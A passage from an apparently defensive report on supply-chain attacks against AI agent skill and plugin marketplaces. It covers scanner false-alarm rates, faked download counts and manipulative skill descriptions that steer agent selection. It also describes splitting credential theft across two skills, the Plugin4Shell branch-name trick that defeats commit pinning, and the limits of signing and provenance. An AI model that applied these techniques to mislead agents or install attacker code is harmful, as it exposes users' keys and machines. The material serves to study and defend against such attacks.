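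The same scanner would have done much better on ClawHub in early February. It would have caught 324 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found and flagged 126 of the 2,516 others, so 72 percent of its alarms would have been correct. During such a mass attack, a marketplace could reasonably hide every flagged skill and review complaints afterwards. At the lower rate, the same policy would hide thousands of honest authors' skills to stop 149 attacks.

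For half the alarms to be correct at the lower rate, the scanner could flag only about 0.15 percent of harmless skills, or one in 660. Of the scanners Yang and colleagues tested, only ClawHub's own rule engine came close to that limit. It flagged none of the 591 harmless skills, but it missed almost 93 percent of the attacks.

Requiring two scanners to agree removes fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent, because different scanners make false alarms for the same reasons, such as ordinary use of a credential, and so would often flag the same harmless skills. If the errors were independent, two scanners like the one above would both flag about 142 malicious skills and 246 harmless ones, and more than a third of the alarms would be correct.

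Users will probably also learn to ignore warnings if nearly half of a marketplace's skills carry one. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* notes that the people who install skills are often ordinary employees, not developers. They can't easily tell a real warning from a false one.

### Gaming popularity and selection

Users don't pick skills at random, so the share of installs that are malicious can differ from the share of listings that are malicious. If 0.16 percent of skills were malicious but each had ten times as many installs as the average skill, about 1.6 percent of installs would be malicious.

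Attackers can raise those numbers without putting anything suspicious in the skill. According to Corbridge, the researcher behind "What would Elon do?" found that he could add as many fake downloads as he liked because ClawHub's download counter required no login, did not limit repeated requests and had no defense against automation. The TrojanPony campaign used GitHub stars for the same purpose. A scanner that reads only the skill's files will not detect either tactic. The marketplace has to protect its counters, for example by counting each signed-in account once and slowing down repeated requests.

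Attackers can also exploit a skill's name and description. Some agents find new skills themselves as well as choosing among installed ones. Koi's OpenClaw agent, for example, regularly picked up new skills from ClawHub before the audit. An attacker can write a description that claims a wide range of tasks or calls the skill the required first step for a common job. Such a description might contain no false statements or forbidden phrases, and an honest but boastful author might write the same thing.

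A skill's name or length doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues found some of the worst attacks in skills called math-calculator, email and pptx. The length of SKILL.md had no measurable relation to the number of harmful elements in the skill.

A marketplace could test for manipulative descriptions by giving an agent ordinary requests and measuring how often it chooses the new skill over established ones. If the agent chooses a weather forecast skill for spreadsheet requests, a reviewer should read that skill's description. This test would not catch a malicious spreadsheet skill that the agent chooses only for spreadsheet requests.

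### Harm split between skills

Scanners often rely on combinations of actions to detect malicious skills. A skill that reads a key and sends data to a server may be stealing the key, though either action alone is normal. Of the 157 malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection, 58 both collected credentials and sent data out. The scanner skillscan-security has rules for this combination.

An attacker can avoid such rules by splitting an attack across several skills. For example, one skill might help with troubleshooting and save a report of the user's settings, including keys, in the project folder, while a second shares project reports with an outside service. Each could pass a careful review because neither one both collects keys and sends data out. But an agent with both installed might save the keys with the first and send them out with the second. The Paperclip attacker had already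 spread one attack across several skills that pointed to one another, although a single file still contained all the malicious instructions.

A marketplace can't check every combination of skills. The roughly 85,000 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs, and an attack could also use three skills. The check is better run on a user's own machine, where 20 installed skills form only 190 pairs and a 21st skill would add 20 more. It would have to run again after every update.

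A rule against having both skills that use credentials and skills that send data would reject most people's collections, because many ordinary skills do one or the other. A better check would detect when one skill writes something sensitive to a place where another reads it and sends it on. This requires following files between skills, which is harder than scanning each folder separately, and an agent may also pass information along in its context without writing a file.

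### What ClawHub's screening does, and the case for scanning

ClawHub introduced screening after the reports of February 2026. Penligent, a security company, describes the steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files in a fixed way and computes a SHA-256 hash of the package.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal and uploads the package if there is no adequate earlier record.
3. VirusTotal's model-based tool, Code Insight, analyzes what the skill does.
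4. ClawHub can approve a harmless result automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious skill and blocks a malicious one.
5. It scans active skills again every day and shows the results on the skill's page.

The hash matches only exact copies, so the model's analysis matters more for new attacks. Daily scans also help, because an antivirus company may take weeks after a program's release to identify it as malicious. If the fake TrojanPony skill had gone through this process, its files would at least have reached VirusTotal.

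Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the new screening had not blocked. OpenClaw removed the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Koi had counted hundreds of malicious skills in February, but the lower number is only weak evidence that the screening worked, because the two searches used different methods and Unit 42 may have missed others.

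Scanning works best against attackers who upload in bulk. Almost all of the ClawHavoc skills used nearly the same instructions, so one good detection rule could have removed hundreds of them. Attackers who have to disguise each skill differently can publish far fewer.

Combining the methods in stages also deals with much of the base-rate problem. Liu and colleagues processed 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server. Their first stage cut the number to 4,287, and their sandbox cut it to 762 before people had to read any. About one in five of the skills they read was malicious, compared with one in 34 for the hypothetical scanner alone. However, the sandbox missed dormant attacks. A marketplace could accept those misses for most skills and have people read the most popular ones in full, since a missed attack there would reach the most people.

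Passing a scan is still evidence that a skill is safe when attackers have not prepared for the scanner. With the 95 and 5 percent rates from before, a skill that passed on ClawHub in early February would have had a 0.7 percent chance of being malicious, compared with 12 percent for a skill picked at random. But a careful attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes, and this may take little work. Zahn reports that Trail of Bits usually got past the scanners on skills.sh in less than an hour, using standard tricks.

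## Does fixing a skill to one reviewed version keep it safe?

A scan or review applies only to the files examined. Marketplaces use pinning to keep users on those files, so that a publisher who turns malicious, or a thief with the publisher's password, can't deliver other files under the same approval. In September 2026 AIR reported that four major coding agents never checked whether they had received the pinned version, though two of them now do. Even when a pin works, it covers only some of what an agent reads and runs, and it can keep users on a version with a known security hole.

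### How agent products pin a plugin

In ordinary software, developers usually keep their pins in a lockfile. When someone installs an npm package, the installer records there the exact version and hash of the package and all its dependencies. Anyone who later installs from the lockfile gets the same files, and the installer rejects a download with a different hash. The lockfile is part of the developer's project, so a package's publisher can't change it.

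Claude Code takes the pin from the marketplace's catalogue instead, which means that the marketplace's owner decides when it moves. Anthropic lets a catalogue point to several kinds of source, and only some of them allow an exact pin:

| Where the plugin's files are | What the catalogue entry can fix |
| --- | --- |
| A Git repository, on GitHub or any other host | A branch or tag, or one exact commit |
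| A zip archive | The archive's SHA-256 hash |
| An npm package | A version number |
| A folder in the marketplace's own repository | Nothing separately, because the folder changes with the repository |
| The output of a command that runs on the user's machine | The command, though its output may vary |

A commit makes a good pin because its name is a hash of its contents. If the commit on the user's machine hashes to the name in the catalogue, the user has the files that the reviewer read. Git's 40-character names use SHA-1, an older method for which researchers have made two different files with the same hash, but Git detects files made in the known way. Pinning also saves reviewers work, since they can compare a proposed version with the last approved one and read only the lines that changed.

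But a commit's name doesn't show who wrote the files. On GitHub, a repository shares storage with its forks, copies that other people make to change, so GitHub may serve a stranger's commit from the original repository's address. A reviewer who approves a new pin only because the address belongs to a well-known project could approve an outsider's code.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR's researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman named the flaw Plugin4Shell. The affected agents downloaded a plugin's repository, told Git to switch to the pinned commit, and installed the resulting files if Git reported success. But the same Git command accepts the name of a branch, and Git allows a branch to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. AIR's attack works as follows:

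1. A marketplace reviews a harmless plugin and pins it to commit *h*.
2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with the name *h*, puts different files on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent downloads the repository. Git sets up a local copy of the default branch, so the user's machine now has both a commit and a branch called *h*.
4. The agent tells Git to check out *h*, and Git chooses the branch.
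5. The command succeeds, so the agent installs the attacker's files and reports a clean installation at the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit and then checked out FETCH_HEAD, Git's name for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also called FETCH_HEAD, Git checked out that branch instead.

The attacker needs to control the plugin's repository, but not the marketplace. A dishonest author already controls the repository, and others can take it over by stealing a maintainer's account or claiming an abandoned repository, as in AIR's SkillJacking study.

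The attack works without breaking the hash, because the agents used *h* to request a version but didn't check that what they received matched it. According to The Next Web, the fix is one line of code that runs after the checkout, gets the hash of the commit now in the folder from Git, and stops the agent unless it equals *h*. An attacker can give a branch any name, but Git calculates a commit's hash from its contents, so the attacker's files would fail this check.

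### Automatic updates and the missing click

New users have to choose to install a plugin, but existing users whose agents update plugins automatically can receive the attacker's version without doing anything. In the attack AIR describes, the attacker first publishes a harmless update. The marketplace reviews it and moves the pin to the new commit. The attacker then creates the branch with the matching name, and each agent that updates afterwards installs the files from that branch.

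The harmless update gives agents a reason to download the plugin again. It also passes review, because the attacker doesn't create the malicious branch until the review is over. A marketplace that checked every update as carefully as a new submission, as Badhe and Tiwari propose, would still have approved it.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" and says it left millions of agents vulnerable, but an attacker could probably have reached far fewer people without a click. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot the trick worked only for plugins on other hosts, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. The plugin also had to come from a marketplace with automatic updates on, which in Claude Code usually means an official one. On 21 September the German technology blogger Sakis cited The Register's report that nobody knew of an actual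 attack.

The flaw was still serious for users who met the conditions, and they were often careful. A company might keep its plugins on its own Git server, review every version and pin the approved one. If an attacker took over one developer's account on that server, the pin would not have protected the other developers' machines.

### What a marketplace could have done

A marketplace can confirm that commit *h* contains the reviewed files, but the agent interprets the pin later, on the user's machine. AIR therefore argues that no marketplace could fully fix the problem. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support. GitHub's rule doesn't stop the attack on Gemini CLI either, because FETCH_HEAD doesn't look like a hash.

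That argument is strongest for marketplaces that link to other people's repositories. A marketplace can instead copy each reviewed plugin into its own repository or offer it as a zip archive with a hash. The plugin's author can't add a branch there, so an attacker loses the control they need. But the marketplace then has to handle every update itself, and its account becomes a more valuable target. Copying also protects users only when they install from that marketplace, and many add several, so the agents needed the missing check either way.

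AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says that no customers of either product were affected. That may well be true, but selling these products gives AIR a reason to stress how little other marketplaces could do.

### How the four companies responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four companies in June. Anthropic released a corrected version of Claude Code on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. On 4 August Google confirmed that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not patch it. AIR verified OpenAI's fix for Codex on 12 August and published its findings on 17 September. Ten days later the technology site Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages:

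| Product | Corrected version | Public record | What users can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Release notes do not mention the fix | Update |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | None as of 27 September | No changelog entry about checking the commit | Use only plugins hosted on GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June | Switch to another agent |

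Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Security tools that search for known flaws by CVE number would have given no warning.

GitHub publicly responded that its platform blocks the branch names in question. But its instructions for Copilot's command-line agent explain how to add a marketplace from another host, using a GitLab address as the example. Digital Matters reports that GitHub's plugin reference describes pinned plugins as immune to branch changes.

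It isn't clear which Copilot product AIR tested. GitHub's release notes list pinning to an exact commit as a new feature in version 1.0.70-0 of the command-line agent. That version seems to date from about July, after AIR had reported the flaw, so AIR may have tested an earlier form of pinning or another Copilot product.

Users who can't update can turn off automatic plugin updates. The pin can still fail in the same way when a user starts an update, but the attacker then has to wait for the user to act.

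### What a working pin leaves open

Suppose the agent does check the commit, and a user has pinned the PDF skill from the first section. The pin covers SKILL.md, forms.md and the Python script, but if the script installs a library without naming an exact version, the user gets whatever version the registry has when the script runs.

The attack on Axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week, shows how a pinned skill could still install malicious code. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the attacker published a malicious package and, minutes later, two Axios releases that listed it as a dependency, which was a one-line change. A skill that a marketplace had reviewed and pinned months earlier could have installed one of those releases if its script downloaded the latest version of Axios. The skill's author can prevent this by including a lockfile, so that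 the pinned commit also fixes the package versions.

An author can't do this for packages that the agent picks itself. As Monperrus explains, coding agents are productive partly because they install what they need without asking a person at each step. If the PDF skill's script fails, the agent may find and install another library that neither the skill nor its lockfile mentions. The agent's software would have to limit what it can install, for example by sending all installations through a registry of approved packages.

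Pinning a skill also fixes the address of any MCP server it uses but not the tools on that server, which can change after the review. Web pages that the skill uses can change too. Kapner's article for Red Hat (2026) describes how these parts can form a chain in which a skill uses a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The user agreed to one installation and never approved the later steps separately.

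Before approving a pin, a reviewer can check every script, package, server and web address the plugin relies on. The reviewer can list those whose content the pinned commit does not fix and note who can change each one. A plugin with only text and a self-contained script will produce a short list. If the list is long, the pin provides much less protection than the reviewer might expect, and the reviewer may want to remove some of the connections or limit the agent's permissions.

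Pinning also preserves any mistakes in the original review. A marketplace could automatically pin every plugin to its latest commit without reviewing any of them. Its catalogue would look the same as one whose owner had studied each version, because each entry contains only a hash. Pinning AIR's landing-page skill would have kept its look-alike link in place. Users therefore need to know which version was pinned, who reviewed it and what they examined.

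### The cost of staying on an old version

Users who pin a skill to one version don't receive security fixes until someone updates the pin. If the PDF skill's script has a flaw that lets a specially made form run commands, the author may fix it within a day while users of the pinned version stay exposed for months. The fix may also put those users in more danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw is.

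A pinned version can also stay in use after it is found to be malicious. When a marketplace removes a listing, the copies on users' machines remain, and an organization with its own catalogue may keep installing the bad commit if the repository still exists. Marketplaces can reduce this risk by publishing a list of withdrawn hashes that agents check before they load a plugin. The list has to reach users who have turned updates off, so it can't depend on the update mechanism.

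Claude Code users can be put at risk both by delaying updates and by installing them immediately. Some organizations freeze the agent at one version and use the release notes to decide when to update. The notes for 2.1.179 mentioned scrolling and connection problems but not Plugin4Shell, so these organizations had no reason to hurry until AIR published its findings three months later. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported on 30 October that Cursor had taken down a malicious extension with that name and version number. Someone who always installed the newest version immediately would have been at greater risk from it.

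### Waiting before accepting a new version

A waiting period is a compromise between freezing a version and always taking the newest. The user's software ignores each new version until it has been public for a set time, which gives others a chance to discover an attack first. Package managers have begun to support this. For example, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, added a minimum release age setting in September 2025.

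The benefit depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. The attacks in earlier sections give a rough idea:

| Attack | Time from release to discovery | With a 7-day wait | With a 30-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TanStack packages on npm | 20 to 26 minutes | Avoided | Avoided |
| Two Python packages from the Paperclip attacker | Less than two hours | Avoided | Avoided |
| The Paperclip skills | 21 days | Not avoided | Avoided |
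| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | About five weeks | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| SolarWinds Orion | About nine months | Not avoided | Not avoided |

The table covers well-known cases rather than a random sample, and it can't include attacks that nobody has found. The Paperclip case is still useful because the same attacker released similar malware as packages and as skills, and defenders found the packages far sooner. Security companies and researchers watch package registries closely, but far fewer seem to watch skill marketplaces that way. A waiting period of a few days would stop many attacks on npm, but it may be too short for skills.

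Waiting to install a new version protects people partly because others install it first and may notice an attack. Andres Freund, for example, found the XZ backdoor because he was running the new version on a test system. If everyone waited a week, some attacks might go unnoticed until the week was over. But people who look for malware can check new releases before ordinary users install them. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack packages, and Zenity found the Paperclip skills by running them in a test environment. A marketplace could also run its own tests during the waiting period instead of relying on outsiders.

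Attackers can write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period has passed. Scanners could still find it in the files, but a test run might miss it, and Liu and colleagues' 60-second tests already left many suspicious skills unresolved. Waiting also doesn't protect against changes to a web page or an MCP server, which can happen without a new version.

A commit's age has to be measured from a time that the publisher can't choose. Git stores a date with every commit, but the author's computer supplies it, so an attacker can make a new commit look a month old. A marketplace should count from the day it first received the commit. The agent must also check the hash after download, or a Plugin4Shell attacker could wait until a harmless commit had reached the required age and then create the branch.

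Security fixes need an exception, since a known flaw may be more dangerous than an unexamined update. The exception should depend on a public advisory from someone other than the publisher, such as a registry or an independent security team. If the publisher alone could declare an update urgent, attackers would do so too. Anthropic's unannounced fix would not have qualified, but a week's delay would have done little harm because the details stayed private until September. Delay is more dangerous when a fix and the details of the flaw come out on the same day, because attackers can immediately exploit the flaw against anyone still waiting to update.

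The right delay also depends on what a plugin contains. A skill with only writing advice rarely needs an urgent correction, so its users can stay on a reviewed version for months and miss little beyond improvements to the text. Scripts, the libraries they use, and the agent itself need prompt fixes. An organization could therefore freeze text-only skills until someone reviews the changes, wait several weeks before updating plugins with scripts, and wait a few days before updating the agent.

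## What does a digital signature on a skill prove?

A pinned hash fixes which files an agent accepts, but it doesn't show who wrote or approved them. Publishers can show this by signing their files, but a valid signature doesn't mean the files are safe. SolarWinds signed its own backdoored updates, and the TrojanPony attacker loaded malware through a genuine signed updater.

A signature on the PDF skill from the first section can show that its files are intact and that a particular party approved them. Showing that the files came from a particular commit in the developer's repository requires provenance, which is a separate signed record. Neither the signature nor the provenance can show that the skill is safe, because a publisher can sign harmful instructions as easily as harmless ones.

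### From a key to a verified folder

NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own products. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, it uses OpenSSF Model Signing, a format for AI models that also works for other folders of files. NVIDIA explains that, for models, the signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole bundle. For a skill, the signature goes into a separate file at the top of the skill's folder.

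To check a skill, the user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate. A certificate is a file that links a public key to its owner, and a root certificate is one the user has chosen to trust without further proof. The user runs a verification program, which recomputes the hashes and checks that the signing key traces back to the root certificate. In strict mode, it also rejects a folder with extra files. Otherwise an attacker could add a file of instructions, like the one in the Paperclip skills, without changing anything NVIDIA had signed.

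Signature verification depends on having the right root certificate, which NVIDIA tells users to download from its skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository could replace both the certificate and the skills, and a new user's check would succeed. Only users who had kept an older copy of the certificate would see the check fail.

In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, signing comes after a security scan, a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work, and a written account of the skill's owner and risks. The signature lets users confirm that they have the folder NVIDIA reviewed, but they still depend on the quality of that review. NVIDIA warns that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". The signature also doesn't cover anything outside the folder. If AIR's landing-page skill had carried a valid signature, the signature check would have passed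 both before and after AIR changed the web page.

### How Sigstore replaces long-lived keys

Publishers have traditionally kept one signing key for years. They have to store it safely, and a thief who copies it can sign files until someone notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses a new key for each signature instead. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describe the steps:

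1. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues an identity token. An automated release job can get its own token.
2. The signing tool creates a pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the developer's email address or to the release job. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
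4. The tool signs the file and discards the private key.
5. The tool records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, or obtains a signed timestamp. Either one shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

A user can check the result years later. The verification program tests the signature, the certificate and the evidence of when the signing took place, then compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects. This comparison is essential because anyone with an email address can get a certificate.

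A transparency log such as Rekor is public and append-only, so developers can monitor it for signatures that someone else has made in their name. Rekor does not prevent such signatures or examine the signed files, so it helps only if someone checks the log.

Chainguard, which sells vetted software and skills, disclosed a serious flaw in Sigstore on 3 December 2026. An attacker with one stolen identity token could get a certificate for a degenerate public key, under which one fixed signature is valid for every file. A timestamp attests to the signature, so one timestamp from the ten-minute window would have covered files the attacker made long afterwards. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. Users are protected once they update their verification tools.

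### What provenance adds for a text file

The in-toto framework records how people and machines produced a file. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a project's owner first signs a layout, which lists the required steps, the keys authorized for each one and how files must pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier then checks that these records form an unbroken chain ending in the published file.

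A layout can make a project's safeguards mandatory. It could have required XZ Utils release archives to match the public source, or two machines to produce matching builds of SolarWinds' Orion. The XZ requirement would have helped only if the attacker, a trusted maintainer, could not have signed a more permissive layout.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standardizes the build record, called provenance. Enyedi notes that this record uses the in-toto format and identifies the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. Build level 1 requires provenance to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, and level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from its signing keys. Some papers still mention a fourth level from an older version of SLSA.

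Most SKILL.md files have no build step. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Skills registry threat models* that a skill's published files are usually the same as its repository, so the main question is whether anyone signed them. Build provenance is more useful if a marketplace distributes a packed copy, which someone could have altered during packing, or if the skill includes a compiled program. An in-toto layout could do more for a text-only skill by requiring a review step. A reviewer would sign the hashes of the files they read, and users could check that they had received the same files.

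| Evidence | What a successful check would show about a SKILL.md file |
| --- | --- |
| Signature with a long-lived key | The holder of that key signed this exact text |
| Sigstore signature with a log entry | A named account or release job signed this text while its certificate was valid |
| SLSA build provenance | A particular build service packed the text from a particular commit |
| in-toto layout and step records | Holders of authorized keys recorded each required step, such as a review, on matching files |

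All of these records can contain false statements. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) stress that a valid signature does not show that a record is true or complete. They work for JFrog, which sells software supply chain tools, and propose in-toto records of the agent sessions behind a code change. Such a record could identify the model that drafted a skill and the person who reviewed the draft, but it would not show whether the review was careful.

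### How much evidence package registries offer

Ordinary package registries have had years to adopt signing, but their coverage is still patchy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined packages from five registries, all with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. The table gives the share of packages with each kind of evidence on at least one release:

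| Registry | Identified publisher | Record of the automated release | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm | 100% | 43% | 100% with the registry's key; 43% with Sigstore |
| PyPI | 40% | 40% | 40% with Sigstore |
| Maven Central | 100%, but only the project's registered namespace | None | 99% with the publisher's key |
| crates.io (Rust) | 100% | 13%, without a signed attestation | None; checksum only |
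| RubyGems | None | None | None; checksum only |

The figures cover the records that the study's comparison rules use. A separate query found Sigstore signatures on 5.9 percent of the RubyGems releases. The sample leaves out packages with infrequent releases, so it does not represent the registries as a whole.

npm's 100 percent is less reassuring than it looks. A registry's signature shows that a download matches what someone uploaded, and a thief's upload gets the same signature as the real publisher's, as Nesbitt explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026). Debian's signature carries more information because Debian builds each program on its own machines, from source that a vetted packager uploaded.

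Provenance can also help investigators after an attack. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, the first malicious releases came from the project's real release process and had valid attestations. A later batch had none, because the attackers uploaded it with a leaked token. The attestations did not stop the first batch, but they helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

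### Rejecting a release with weaker evidence

The package manager pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence. The policy is meant to catch someone who steals a publishing token and uploads a version by hand. Santos-Grueiro tested it on 1,000 popular npm packages, and the latest versions of 16 failed to install. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package, caused 14 of the failures.

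The policy can detect a loss of evidence only if a package had evidence before, and only 17.5 percent of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware did. In a set of reconstructed attacks with 41 malicious releases, the policy flagged 17, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those past it by adding evidence. For example, a thief with a publishing token could run a release job in their own repository, which would produce genuine provenance for the wrong source. Waiting one day before accepting a new release would have kept out 36 of the 41.

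Checking that each release has the same signer as the last would close part of this gap, but comparing the full signing identity produces too many alerts. Santos-Grueiro found that this identity changed between releases at least once in 75.8 percent of packages with two or more Sigstore-signed releases. Most changes were harmless. The certificate includes the Git branch or tag, so a project that tags every release gets a slightly different identity each time. A useful check would ignore routine tag changes but still compare the repository and the release job.

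The repository's name is not enough either, because an attacker can claim an abandoned GitHub username and reuse the repository's name. npm's settings for automated publishing had this problem because they identified a trusted repository by name instead of by its permanent ID. Nesbitt reports that npm now cancels such a setting if nobody has validated it within 48 hours.

Signing tools also cause trouble for their users. Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 GitHub issues from November 2021 to November 2025 about Sigstore and four similar systems. Complaints centered on command-line tools, configuration and verification. Short-lived keys had removed much of the work of managing keys, but users now had to coordinate several services and write rules about which identities to accept. Reports declined for several of the tools and rose for one, OpenPubKey.

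These counts don't measure how often people make mistakes, and someone who gives up on verification may never file an issue. One of the researchers, Santiago Torres-Arias, helped create Sigstore, which makes the critical findings more credible. The findings are especially concerning for skills, because the people who install them are often not developers and would probably find it even harder than developers do to write rules about signing identities.

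### Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves signing to each product

On 6 August 2026, a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for bundles of skills and MCP servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as its partners and says Google joined the same day. According to API Evangelist, Anthropic was not on the steering committee or among the makers of compatible products at launch.

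The Agent Plugins specification does not require signatures or provenance. It permits ten top-level fields in a plugin's manifest, including its name, version, author and repository, but none for a signature or hash. A compatible product must check that the manifest is well formed and that the plugin's files stay inside its folder. It does not have to check who wrote the files, and anyone can type any name in the author field.

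This was deliberate. Kirschner (2026), writing for the project in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that each product remains responsible for publisher identity, provenance and signatures. Leaving these to each product made it easier for competing companies to agree on a format. A product can still add a signature in the part of the plugin reserved for its own data, but other products ignore that part, so signing a plugin for one product doesn't protect people who install it in another.

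Most skill marketplaces do not establish a skill's provenance. In February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, required no signature or formal review before publication (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*). It has since added scanning, but a scan does not identify the author. In June, Nesbitt found that provenance was mostly absent from skill registries. Some offered it for plugins but not for skills, apparently because they treated only plugins as code. Claude Code's pins do not identify a signer. For Codex, OpenAI's *Build plugins* shows how to add a marketplace from a Git branch, whose contents can change.

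A few smaller projects do support signing. Every plugin in the marketplace described in Microsoft's *Tutorial 10 — Plugin Marketplace* carries a signature. Animus' *Plugin signing* describes a weaker default for a small agent tool, which checks a signature if there is one but installs unsigned plugins with a warning. An attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature. Organizations can prevent this by turning on an optional rule that requires signatures from a list of trusted publishers.

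Signing also doesn't protect users who get their copy from somewhere else. Apache Magpie's official release is a signed source archive, but its marketplace entries point to a Git tag, so someone who installs from the marketplace never uses the signed archive.

### Proposals for signing skills and registries

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes recording the result of any review in the signed manifest. A skill starts as "unverified". It becomes "declared" when a trusted signer has read it and vouches that its effects stay within a stated list, and "tested" when it has also passed adversarial trials. A fourth level, which Metere calls aspirational, requires a formal proof. Each signer may grant only the levels that the operator has authorized for that signer, so an unknown author can't label a skill as tested.

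The level determines how often the agent must ask its user before doing something it can't undo, such as sending an email. This would reduce the number of prompts that people approve without reading. But "declared" still depends on one signer's judgment, and trials can miss an instruction that takes effect only in unusual circumstances.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that a skill's folder include analyses of what its scripts can do, along with proofs that the agent's software could recheck without trusting whoever produced them. These would provide evidence about the skill's behavior, which authorship records do not address. Such evidence is easier to produce for scripts than for instructions in prose.

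Another proposal concerns which registry a package came from. Suppose a company keeps a private skill called "expenses" and an attacker publishes a public one with the same name and a higher version number. An installer that searches both places may choose the attacker's. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this attack, called dependency confusion, in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations. Skills are exposed too. Nesbitt found that installers often turn to a public registry such as npm when a skill index has no match.

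*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that both the publisher and the registry sign each package. The company's installer would store the private registry's public-key fingerprint and the names that registry controls. It would then reject an "expenses" package that had only the public registry's signature, whatever its version number. None of the eight package systems McCann compared combined mandatory signatures from publisher and registry with enforcement by the installer.

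The company still has to set up those fingerprints correctly, and an attacker who can change them can redirect the installer. McCann's design also assumes that nobody has broken into the private registry or stolen its key. A registry's signature on a public skill would show where the skill came from but would not make its author more trustworthy.

### Is it worth knowing which stranger signed?

For most public skills, a signature largely just shows which stranger wrote the agent's instructions. A Sigstore certificate may name an email address created that same day, and the publisher karli-paperclip could easily have signed every malicious version. Banning the account would do little to hold the attacker accountable, because they could open another.

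Signatures help more when users know which publisher they want. If the real Paperclip project had signed its skills, an agent that accepted Paperclip skills only with that project's signature would have rejected the copies. But someone has to tell the agent in advance which identity is the right one, and users who found the copies through a trending list might have accepted whichever identity came with them. A marketplace is better placed to supply the right identity, since it can verify a well-known publisher once for all its users.

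An alert about a changed signer could catch an attacker who takes over a repository but cannot use its release process. It would miss one who controls the release process, as in the TanStack attack, or who steals the account already recorded as the publisher. One malicious release of axios listed the same publisher account as the maintainers' previous release. Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that such alerts would catch fewer attacks on npm than a short waiting period. Still, a marketplace that already keeps signing records can check for a new signer with little extra work, and could hold updates from new signers for a person to read.

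Revocation works differently with short-lived keys. A publisher who loses a conventional key can announce that nobody should accept it any longer. With Sigstore, the key no longer exists, so users must stop accepting an identity or reject particular files by their hashes. The publisher can search the transparency log for everything signed during a break-in, which would allow a more precise response than many skill registries now make. Nesbitt found that several registries hide all of a publisher's skills when they ban the account, so one release by a thief can cause years of legitimate work to be hidden.

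Someone other than the author can sign a skill. For example, a company can have its own security team read each skill and sign the version it approves, then set its agents to reject everything else. The signature then identifies a reviewer whom the company knows and can question, even though the author may still be a stranger.

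## How should instructions that an agent fetches on a schedule be delivered?

A signature stays valid after the publisher replaces the file it covers. If a company signs version 7 of an instruction file and later finds a dangerous mistake in it, anyone who kept a copy can still offer version 7 to agents, and the signature check will pass. The problem is worst for files that agents fetch on a schedule, because every fetch gives whoever controls the server or the network another chance to deliver an old version.

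### Attacks that a valid signature does not stop

In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old signed version that has a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the version that clients already have, so they never detect that a fix exists. A mix-and-match attack combines signed files from different releases. Suppose version 1 of the PDF skill has an instruction in SKILL.md to reject forms that contain web links, and version 2 moves that check into the script. An attacker who pairs the new SKILL.md with the old script produces a skill without the check, although the author signed both files.

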